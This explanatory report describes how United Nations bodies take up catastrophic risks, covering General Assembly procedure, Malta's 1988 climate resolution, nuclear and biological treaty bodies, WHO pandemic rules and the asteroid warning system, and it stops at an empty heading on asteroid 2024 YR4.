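# Engaging United Nations bodies on catastrophic and existential risk

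## How a risk gets onto the United Nations agenda

Fifty-one governments founded the United Nations (UN) in 1945 to keep the peace and work together on problems that cross borders, and it now has 193 members. Parts of the organisation deal with nuclear weapons, epidemics, climate change, asteroids and artificial intelligence (AI), any of which might kill a large share of humanity, but no part is responsible for all of these dangers. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) mapped the treaties and institutions in the field and found no central body with the power to foresee these catastrophes or coordinate a response. People who want the UN to act therefore have to approach its bodies one at a time. What they can achieve depends on what each body may legally do and on how a concern becomes an instruction to UN staff.

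### Global catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers roughly agree on these definitions but disagree about their exact boundaries.

Rhodes and Kemp count a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note published by the UN's disaster reduction office, uses a looser test. It describes a disaster that governments and companies together could not control, that could kill at least 10% of people or change humanity's course, and from which recovery is still possible. Stauffer and colleagues call the 10% figure arbitrary. Some researchers prefer 25%, combined with severe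 disruption of critical systems such as food supply within a set period. With about 8 billion people alive, the lower threshold means about 800 million deaths and the higher one 2 billion. COVID-19, with an estimated 6 to 20 million deaths, falls far short of both. Critics object that a death toll alone sets no time limit and leaves out social and ecological damage that could make a later catastrophe more likely.

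Definitions of existential risk differ on whether to include survival in a diminished state. Stauffer and colleagues count only extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Rhodes and Kemp include any drastic and permanent curtailment of progress, so a stable world that could never recover its prospects would meet their definition but might not meet Stauffer and colleagues'. In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an effort to "better define and identify" such risks.

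### Which bodies can bind whom

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. These recommendations do not bind governments, even those that voted for them. The exceptions are decisions about running the UN itself. According to a legal opinion in *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a manual for diplomats by the UN's training institute, UNITAR, decisions on the budget, each member's share of it and internal administration bind everyone, including states that voted against them. The Assembly can also create new bodies and give orders to UN staff. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, lists peace operations and commissions of inquiry among the bodies the Assembly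 has set up. In August 2025, the Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI.

The Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind every member state when it acts under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace. A decision on substance needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Assembly has two procedures for responding to a deadlocked Council. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950 it can meet in emergency session within 24 hours, and since 2022 it has held a debate after each veto. An emergency session gives the Assembly no additional powers, as Gaston points out, so any measure that needs to be compulsory still has to go back to the Council.

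The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, headed by the Secretary-General. Member states authorise its work through formal instructions called mandates. Secretary-General Guterres's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) describes mandates as the "property and responsibility" of member states. An official who worries about supervolcanoes can write about them and brief diplomats, but cannot start a programme without a mandate.

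Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) are separate organisations with their own members, governing bodies and budgets. The Assembly can ask them to act but cannot order them to. Most of their decisions are advice to their members, though the WHO can adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out. Treaty bodies serve a single treaty, and their decisions apply only to the states that have joined it. These bodies vary greatly in size. When Rhodes and Kemp did their mapping, the organisation for the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff and a budget of some €70 million a year, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people.

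The UN is funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are dues. Each member must pay its share, and one that falls two years behind can lose its General Assembly vote. Voluntary contributions come from governments and other donors, often for a stated purpose. In 2023, voluntary contributions made up 80% of UN funding and donors had earmarked 85% of that money, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). Donors had therefore earmarked about two-thirds of all UN funding. Advocates can ask a single interested government to fund work that the membership will not finance through dues, but that work could lose its funding if the donor loses interest.

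### From concern to mandate

Scientists and campaigners can write a draft General Assembly resolution on a risk, but a member state has to sponsor it. The draft must also relate to an item on the Assembly's agenda. If no item fits, the sponsor writes to the Secretary-General to request one, enclosing a memorandum explaining why and, if possible, a draft resolution. The General Committee, a steering group that includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, then recommends whether to include the item, and the Assembly decides.

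A sponsor who uses an existing agenda item avoids one obstacle, because new items are currently unwelcome in the General Assembly. Global Issues' *The UN General Assembly, Over Burdened with Repetitive Resolutions, Aims at Revitalization* (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, asked its committees to merge similar items, adopt fewer and shorter resolutions, and take up some subjects only every second or third year.

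Negotiation usually starts among like-minded countries or within a regional group and then widens. Many texts go through one of the Assembly's six Main Committees, on which every member state sits. The First Committee deals with disarmament, for example, and the Second with economic and environmental questions. Delegates haggle over single words because the wording affects what the Assembly commits to. If it "takes note of" a report, it expresses neither approval nor disapproval, whereas "endorses" and "requests" do commit it to something.

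Sponsors normally try to have the Assembly adopt a text by consensus, without a vote. A recommendation's influence depends only on the governments that support it, so the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* stresses the importance of the widest possible agreement. Any member can end consensus by asking for a vote. The text then passes by a simple majority, or by two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security or the budget. Abstentions are not counted as votes. An objector can therefore bargain over wording, because sponsors will make concessions to avoid a vote, but it cannot block the text.

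The practice of adopting texts by consensus is under strain. In late 2025 Denmark, speaking for the European Union, complained that members had forced votes on almost all the texts in one committee that had previously passed by consensus, as a United Nations meeting record shows. A declaration on noncommunicable diseases and mental health failed to win consensus that September. It passed nearly three months later with 175 countries in favour, over strong objections from the United States, Devex reported. Even a text on International Coffee Day went to a vote, passing by 150 to 1 with one abstention, according to a table from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026). These texts still passed, but not as the shared position of all members, and that status is a large part of a non-binding text's value.

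Before any vote on a text that would cost money, the Secretary-General must estimate the expense and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, must report on it. Even a request for a new study or expert group triggers this procedure. Costed drafts must reach the Fifth Committee by 1 December each year, so a slow negotiation can miss the deadline. In practice the committee aims for consensus, according to a UNITAR briefing, so a state that is reluctant to pay can bargain again after losing the argument on substance.

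Sponsors often avoid that fight by having the Assembly order the work "within existing resources". UN Secretary-General Guterres found that more than 15% of the resolutions it adopted in 2024 required new activities on those terms, and that the phrase was over four times as common as in 2000. He asked governments to stop the practice. In March 2026 they adopted a resolution on how they create and review mandates, by 168 votes to 4, but its text, reproduced in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026), still allows for absorbing costs within existing resources "where appropriate".

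Once the Assembly has adopted the text, staff have a mandate and start work. Most sponsors also include two clauses, one asking the Secretary-General for a report and one placing the item on the agenda of a later session, so that delegates have a report to discuss and a session in which to discuss it. Without both, the Assembly may stop discussing a subject after a single debate.

Failed proposals leave thinner records than successful ones, so any account of where they fail is partly a judgement. The Assembly seems to vote down few proposals, because sponsors count their support first. Many drafts are dropped earlier. Gaston reports that during the session that ended in September 2026, several states circulated a text urging Security Council members to respect the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute abstain from certain votes, but nobody tabled it. Other drafts fail during negotiation.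 In December 2025 the chief negotiator of the Assembly's main humanitarian resolution, which had had consensus for 33 years, withdrew the draft after two delegations tabled amendments, according to a United Nations meeting record. The least visible failures come after adoption, when no one has the money or time to carry out the mandate. Member states have issued mandates through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946, and a new one has to compete with the thousands still active.

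### How outside groups get access

Non-governmental organisations cannot table proposals or vote, but they have three main ways to get into UN meetings. The most durable is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council, the UN's 54-member body for economic and social affairs. A committee of 19 governments screens applications, and a hostile member can delay one for years by asking further questions. Groups with consultative status receive passes to UN buildings and can attend the Council's public meetings, submit written statements and in some cases speak. They do not gain access to the General Assembly's negotiations.

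Accreditation covers a single conference or process. The organisers or the member states set the terms, and governments can often object to particular groups. Technical conferences tend to be easier to enter than negotiations. In May 2022, Clarissa Rios Rojas of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) spoke at the UN's main disaster reduction conference and invited participants to join an expert group on governing catastrophic risk (CSER, *Clarissa Rios Rojas presented at the UN Global Platform*, 2022).

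Outsiders can also work through a government, which may ask them for advice, host an event with them or put an expert on its delegation. This third route depends entirely on the government's goodwill, but it is the only one that can lead to a state formally proposing an outsider's idea.

### Malta and the climate, 1988

Climate change took this last route, after much of the preparation had been done. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* traces the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, to a 1985 scientific meeting in Villach, Austria. The WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and an international science council then set up a small advisory group. American officials distrusted the group, and the US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The United States pressed for an "intergovernmental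 mechanism" instead, probably in part to keep control over any talk of government action. The WMO's Executive Council asked for one in May 1987. In its 1988 resolution, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, the council agreed to establish the panel and had it report to the governing bodies of the WMO and UNEP.

David Attard, a law professor, had warned Malta's government about the climate, and Malta wanted to show that a small country could shape international affairs, according to Climate Home News (2018). It had done so before with its 1967 proposal on the seabed, which contributed to the UN's law of the sea convention. On 9 September 1988 its ambassador sent the Secretary-General Malta's *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988), which proposed a declaration that the climate was part of the "common heritage of mankind". Malta had used that phrase for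 the seabed, where it implied that no state could own the resource and that all should share in running it. The Assembly had asked the WMO to study climate change as early as 1974, but it had never had an agenda item devoted to the subject.

The item went onto the agenda on 23 September. Malta's foreign minister, Vincent Tabone, opened the debate on 24 October. A dozen other countries backed the call to act but disagreed mildly about the legal framing and about which institution should take charge. The Second Committee discussed the item that week, and Malta introduced its draft there on 2 November, titled *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988). Informal consultations followed. The concessions made to reach agreement included dropping "common heritage" from the title, and the UN General Assembly's final text was called *Protection of global climate for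 present and future generations of mankind* (1988).

| | Malta's first draft | Resolution as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Climate as "common heritage of mankind" | Protection "for present and future generations" |
| Call to act | "urgent action must be taken" | "necessary and timely action should be taken" |
| Deadline for a review of the problem | "possibly within the next eighteen months" | "as soon as possible" |
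| The new climate panel | The Assembly "welcomes" it | The Assembly "endorses" its creation |

Malta gave up the legal claim in its title, the urgency and the date. It kept a sentence recognising climate change as "a common concern of mankind", and the final text supported the IPCC more firmly than the first draft had. The Assembly also still asked the heads of the WMO and UNEP, working through the panel, to review possible elements of a future climate convention, which mattered most for what followed. Nineteen countries from every region joined as co-sponsors, including India, Poland and the United Kingdom, and the committee adopted the text without a vote on 23 November, according to its report, the UN General Assembly's *Sauvegarde du climat, patrimoine commun de l'humanité* (1988). The full Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 43/53 on 6 December, 88 days after the letter.

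The resolution also contained the two clauses that keep a subject before the Assembly, one requesting a report from the Secretary-General and one placing the subject on the next session's agenda. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. That same year, the Assembly noted the findings and decided to open negotiations on a climate convention (IPCC, *Timeline*, 2023), which governments adopted in 1992.

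Malta obtained the backing of the whole UN membership for the IPCC, which two UN bodies had already created, and tied the panel's work to the prospect of a treaty. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly credit Malta with founding the panel. It is impossible to say how much later the negotiations would have begun without Malta's initiative. Conditions were unusually favourable: the science was already available, nobody in the debate disputed it, existing organisations could do the work, and the most powerful government had its own reasons for wanting the panel. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly took up a resolution on the International Court of Justice's opinion about states' climate duties and passed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026). The United States voted against the resolution.

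## Nuclear and biological dangers: the treaty bodies and the WHO

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy, whereas climate change did not get its own item on the Assembly's agenda until 1988. Governments have since created several organisations to deal with nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they agreed a treaty against biological weapons. Advocates working on these two dangers seldom need to persuade anyone that the UN should deal with them. Their difficulty is with the powers of the existing bodies, which governments settled long ago and usually change only by consensus.

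### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It inspects under agreements with individual states, and its coverage is thinnest in the countries that have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept an agreement covering all its nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, have no such duty, though each has offered some civilian sites for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities there. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and expelled the inspectors in 2009.

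Inspection, which the IAEA calls safeguards, is largely a form of auditing. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's records, count and weigh items, and take samples. They also leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). It aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within about a year if it would need further enrichment first.

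An audit of declared material can miss an undeclared programme. Iraq ran one in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the IAEA learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally until 2021.

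The IAEA applies safeguards in about 190 states, makes some 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year, and draws a yearly conclusion about each state. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the Security Council, but the IAEA cannot force compliance. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Just before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 440 kg, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment. For months after the attacks, it could not verify where that stock was. Inspectors can work only where the host government lets them in, which also matters for proposals to model an international AI agency on the IAEA.

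### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring network, and about nine-tenths of the planned 337 stations and laboratories have been built. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors detect low-frequency waves in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The first three methods can locate an explosion and estimate its size, but only radioactive traces can prove that it was nuclear. The commission sends data and analysis to its member states, which decide for themselves what happened.

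The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton (the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT). It could miss much smaller explosions. The treaty addresses this gap with on-site inspections, in which a team searches the suspected area, but no one can order an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

Thirty years on, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s, and nine have not ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The negotiators wanted the ban to cover every state able to build a bomb, but the requirement they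 wrote gave each of those states a veto. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. The other governments' restraint is a political choice, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries.

### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has no secretariat or governing council of its own. Under its central bargain, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all parties may share in civilian technology. The parties normally meet every five years, after three preparatory sessions, to review how well they have kept these promises. They bring national statements and working papers and try to agree by consensus on a final document, which can contain political commitments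 but cannot amend the treaty.

The last preparatory session for the 2026 conference, held in 2025, ended without agreement on recommendations or a plan to improve the review process, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*. When diplomats from 130 states met in New York in late April 2026, the United States spent part of the first day objecting to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the conference's failure mainly to one paragraph of an eight-page draft, which said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage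 condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus. He never put the text forward, so no state had to block it formally.

This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Each failure did involve a regional dispute. But Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section of the draft, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation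 and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects. If the conference had set Iran aside, it might have agreed a text, but that text probably would not have addressed most of these disputes.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The legal effects are small, since the treaty remains in force and the IAEA continues its inspections. In practice, such a failure hurts anyone with a proposal for reducing nuclear risk, because a final document is the one place where the nuclear-weapon states and nearly all other states can accept a new commitment together under the treaty. The next chance is years away.

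### The disarmament committee and the panel on nuclear war

Advocates have more opportunity in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, because it decides by majority. Its yearly session begins with a general debate, followed by discussions by theme and then votes. In five weeks in 2024 it adopted 77 draft resolutions, three of them new initiatives on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. The nuclear-armed states can vote against these resolutions and ignore them, but they cannot stop the majority from commissioning a study or opening negotiations, which is how campaigners obtained the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

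A new initiative in 2024 created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, records that Ireland and New Zealand introduced it as part of a coalition of 48 countries. The UN's last study of this breadth dated from 1988. The sponsors placed the text under an existing agenda item, "General and complete disarmament", and kept costs low. The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), provides for 21 volunteers who meet mostly online, with UN rooms and webcasts for up to ten days in each of 2025 and 2026. It invites voluntary contributions to cover the remaining costs.

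The First Committee approved the draft by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, China voted in favour, and the United States abstained. France and the United Kingdom urged other NATO members to vote no, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, but none did. The full General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. Nine NATO members voted in favour, 20 abstained and the United States did not vote, by a count from the Assembly's voting record.

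A British Foreign Office spokesperson said nuclear war would obviously be devastating and added, "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that", according to BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. But the panel has a more specific task, which is to estimate the effects on climate, health, farming and economies, locally and worldwide, over days, weeks and decades, and to show where scientists agree. They disagree about much of this. For example, their models differ on how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere and how long it would stay there. Those figures largely determine whether a war between two countries would cause famine on other continents, and hence whether it could kill 10% of humanity.

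The Secretary-General chose the members from nominations by governments and a public call. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists seven fields of research, from radiation studies to the social sciences. At the first full meeting, in September 2025, members elected the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, told the First Committee that they had formed three working groups:

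- physical effects, including blast, fire, radiation and climate
- direct harm to people, ecosystems, agriculture and animal health
- knock-on damage to economies, government and critical infrastructure

The groups meet every two or three weeks. The panel planned a first round of expert consultations for December 2025. It heard from governments and civil society in New York on 30 April 2026, during the NPT conference. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) says participants suggested using the panel's findings in risk-reduction measures and future disarmament talks. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) listed a further session in Geneva for 14 September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the work as under way. The Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

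Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which slows and softens them but makes the findings hard to disown later. The nuclear panel writes its own conclusions, so no government can weaken them, but none has accepted them in advance. NPT News in Review's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) urged the NPT's members to engage with the panel and with a parallel WHO study of nuclear war's effects on public health. The conference produced no final document, so the members have made no joint commitment to do so.

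### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its nearly 190 parties to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors and no governing council. Its Implementation Support Unit, which had three staff when Rhodes and Kemp studied it, gained a fourth post after the 2022 review conference. The unit organises meetings, helps states write national laws and collects the annual declarations in which parties are supposed to describe their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. Many parties submit no declarations, and the unit has no mandate to judge whether those it receives are true.

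The early history of the convention shows how much a state could hide. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, ratified it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

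A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. In 2022 Russia lodged the first such formal complaint, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons, but cannot use this mechanism to check for a secret programme before an attack. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep such weapons from terrorists, but it does not provide for inspections either.

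Governments once came close to adding inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations, laboratory visits and a permanent organisation. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The subject then largely stayed out of negotiations for two decades.

In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group to strengthen it. The group's topics included verification, and its deadline was the end of 2025. Its most promising proposals were two modest mechanisms, one to review advances in science and another to help poorer countries build up peaceful biology and defences against disease. Negotiators nearly reached consensus on these in December 2024, but they still had no agreed package after their August 2025 session. Verification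 is further off. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify the BWC, but he did not explain how it would work. The next review conference is due by 2027.

### Why one side has inspectors

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 2,500 (2024) | Just over €400 million in its regular budget (2024) |
| Test-ban preparatory commission | Under 300 (2024) | About $130 million (2024) |
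| Chemical weapons organisation | About 500 (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) | About €70 million (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) |
| BWC and its support unit | 4 posts (from 2023) | About $1.4 million (2019) |
| WHO | About 9,400 (January 2025, before large cuts) | About $2.1 billion (average for 2026–27) |

The IAEA and WHO budgets cover much more than catastrophic risk. The IAEA spends well over a third of its regular budget on safeguards, and the WHO spends most of its money on ordinary health work. Even so, the BWC's budget is tiny compared with the others, mainly because it has no inspectors or field staff to deploy.

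Part of the explanation is physical. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and unusual plants can make in quantity. Inspectors can weigh both materials and detect their radiation. Microbes reproduce, so a single vial can seed a large stock, and inspectors can learn little from a missing gram. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine one month and a weapon the next. The BWC bans biological agents according to their purpose, so inspectors would have to judge intent in many thousands of laboratories and factories.

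Politics also favoured nuclear inspection. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and countries that wanted foreign reactors and fuel had a reason to accept inspectors in exchange. There was no similar bargain for biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had already renounced them in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections, and Western governments settled for a treaty without them.

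The chemical weapons treaty shows that the physical explanation is incomplete. Chemical plants also make civilian products and guard commercial secrets, yet an international organisation inspects them. Inspectors have made progress on biology too. In Iraq, UN inspectors traced imports of tens of tonnes of the nutrient mix used to grow bacteria, far more than hospitals could need, which helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme. But the Security Council had given those inspectors unusually strong powers after a war. A routine inspectorate for biology would probably catch large programmes more often than small ones. The BWC's parties have never tried one, in large part because the United States refused in 2001.

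### What the WHO can require in an outbreak

The WHO deals with disease whatever its origin. Its main legal instrument is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries and took their modern form in 2005. Each country must maintain a basic ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. When officials judge that an event may be an international emergency, they must tell the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports or rumours. After consulting a committee of experts, its Director-General can declare an emergency and issue recommendations on matters such as travel and trade.

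Governments may disregard the WHO's recommendations, and the WHO cannot fine them for hiding an outbreak or enter their territory without consent. It declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for weeks. Amendments to the International Health Regulations that entered into force on 19 September 2025 (WHO, 2025) add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but no power to compel governments to act. The United States rejected the amendments and, in January 2026, left the WHO.

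The regulations would help against an engineered pathogen only after people fell ill. The WHO publishes advice on laboratory safety but does not license or inspect the laboratories where such a pathogen might originate.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

COVID-19 also led governments to negotiate a new treaty. The World Health Assembly, in which all the WHO's members sit, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It covers prevention, health systems, research and supply chains. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and only after 60 have done so. The negotiators left the hardest question, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for a separate annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until that annex is finished (WHO, 2026).

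Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make. The main agreement sets a target of 20% of production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Countries were arguing over this kind of exchange before COVID-19. Around 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because companies were using them to develop vaccines the country could not afford. The dispute led to a separate sharing arrangement for influenza in 2011.

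Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The Assembly extended them for up to a year, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before receiving pathogen data. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs raised this demand in September. The African countries have gone further and proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data would stay in the country or region of origin. A company would need both an access agreement with the holder and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

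The objection to strict conditions is that companies may get sequences elsewhere, so the conditions could slow research without securing any vaccines. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, replied that finding data somewhere is different from "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). It argued that countries would share faster if they could see what they received in return. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned two months earlier that ideological polarisation over access threatened the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

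Both sides have a point. In an emergency, a few days' delay in sharing a sequence could lead to many deaths. But pathogen data is the poorer countries' main leverage, and they lose much of it once they share the data. Despite voluntary promises during COVID-19, many of them had to wait while richer countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

Basic parts of the text also remained open in the autumn. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", the possible exclusion of influenza, the choice of laboratories and sequence databases, and the make-up of the advisory group. Delegates told Third World Network that positions were converging and that they saw no reason to rush. In November, however, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom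 Ghebreyesus, urged negotiators to settle for a system that works and improve it later, and pointed out that the UN General Assembly had just called for them to finish.

The November round ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), issued on 13 November, gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Even if governments meet it, 60 of them must still ratify the agreement, so it is unlikely to take effect before 2028. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, has said it will not take part.

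## Asteroids, climate and the hazards without a responsible body

In little more than ten years, governments have built an asteroid warning system that has now handled a real case. They have had few disputes over asteroids, whereas they have argued for decades about who may inspect biological laboratories and who should get vaccines first. Climate change has a much larger scientific panel and a treaty that almost every state has joined, but neither includes a procedure for the most extreme outcomes. No UN body is responsible for very large volcanic eruptions or a worldwide loss of harvests.

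### How the asteroid system works

An asteroid more than 1 km across could cool the whole planet and threaten civilisation. One of 140 m or more could devastate a region, and one of 50 m could destroy a city. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), a survey by the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, reports that astronomers have found over 96% of those more than 1 km across. They have also found more than 11,000 objects above 140 m, probably less than half the total.

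The UN works on asteroids through the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a body of about 100 states that decides by consensus and reports to the General Assembly. After a UN space conference in 1999 called for more cooperation on asteroids, the committee set up a team to propose arrangements. A subcommittee considered the team's proposals in Vienna in February 2013. During that session, a meteor about 20 m across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. The subcommittee endorsed the proposals, and the General Assembly endorsed them in December.

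The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories, research institutes and amateur astronomers who find and track asteroids. NASA, the American space agency, coordinates the network, which operates independently of the UN. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies, including those of the United States, China and Russia, to advise on deflecting an asteroid. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs it, and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs provides its secretariat. Neither group can order a government to do anything. By October 2025 the network had 81 members and the planning group 20, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

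They work to thresholds agreed in advance, which UN-SPIDER's *International Asteroid Warning Network*, a page from the UN space office, sets out for warnings and for preparations on the ground:

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments through the UN | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Not specified |
| SMPAG starts to assess space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
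| Governments should start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |

The UN office sends each warning to all member states, so a country with no telescopes receives the same information as the United States.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

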